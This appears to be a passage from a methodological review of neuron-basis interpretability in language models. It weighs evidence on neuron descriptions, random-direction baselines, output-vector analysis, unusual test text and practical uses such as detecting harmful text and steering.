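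A description of a random direction's most extreme texts might also beat random text, because those texts might have something in common, as the top images for random directions did in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment. Tigges and colleagues include a set of random-direction baselines in their analysis of computational roles, but their abstract gives the results for neurons without comparing them to those baselines. As with AlexNet, even a large gap between neurons and random directions would not rule out the third view.

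Another useful control is a network with random weights, which Heap and colleagues recommend as a routine part of evaluating SAEs. It keeps the neuron axes but removes everything the network has learned. If descriptions of its neurons passed the same tests, the tests would be measuring patterns in text rather than anything learned in training.

### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap judge neurons mainly by what they write to the residual stream. They use a tool called the J-lens to interpret a neuron's output vector, and check their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

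A neuron fails this standard only if a single firing adds two unrelated things, such as "John" and "purple". The "John" neuron described earlier therefore passes, even though it fires in two unrelated contexts. Judging neurons by what they write is reasonable, because the rest of the model receives nothing else from them. But it doesn't measure how well anyone could predict when a neuron will fire.

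The 1% figure would also be more informative with the rate for random directions, which the summary of the findings doesn't give. The output vector of a random direction in the hidden layer is a weighted sum of thousands of neurons' output vectors. That sum would probably look like noise rather than two distinct concepts, so random directions might also have a low rate. The comparison could show that neurons are special only if it counted how often an output vector has any clear meaning.

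Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. For these facts, the neuron basis provides readable parts but not much explanation sparsity.

### Unfamiliar text and practical uses

All of these results depend on the text researchers give the model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that this matters because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behavior in situations nobody has seen yet. A description that works on ordinary web pages may fail there. The post suggests testing unusual text, including nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes, as a minimum standard, that we should learn more from an explanation of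 a model's behavior than from reading the prompt alone.

The objection applies to sparsity as well as to descriptions. A model might need many more neurons to follow an invented pattern than to continue a familiar phrase. That increase would affect a rotated model too, so a comparison between the two bases might still hold on unusual text. Text that makes neurons fire more strongly than anything in a large corpus goes a small way toward what testingthewaters wants, since the descriptions are then used to predict something new.

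Researchers can also compare neurons with trained directions on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by their descriptions, the texts that activated them most and their output vectors, without using labeled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering a model's behavior with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

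A trained classifier learns from labels and can weight every coordinate, so its advantage in detection is unsurprising. The steering result is more favorable to neurons, because the trained methods could use any direction and still did no better overall. It shows that a researcher can find useful directions among the neuron axes without training anything, though not that those axes are the only good ones.
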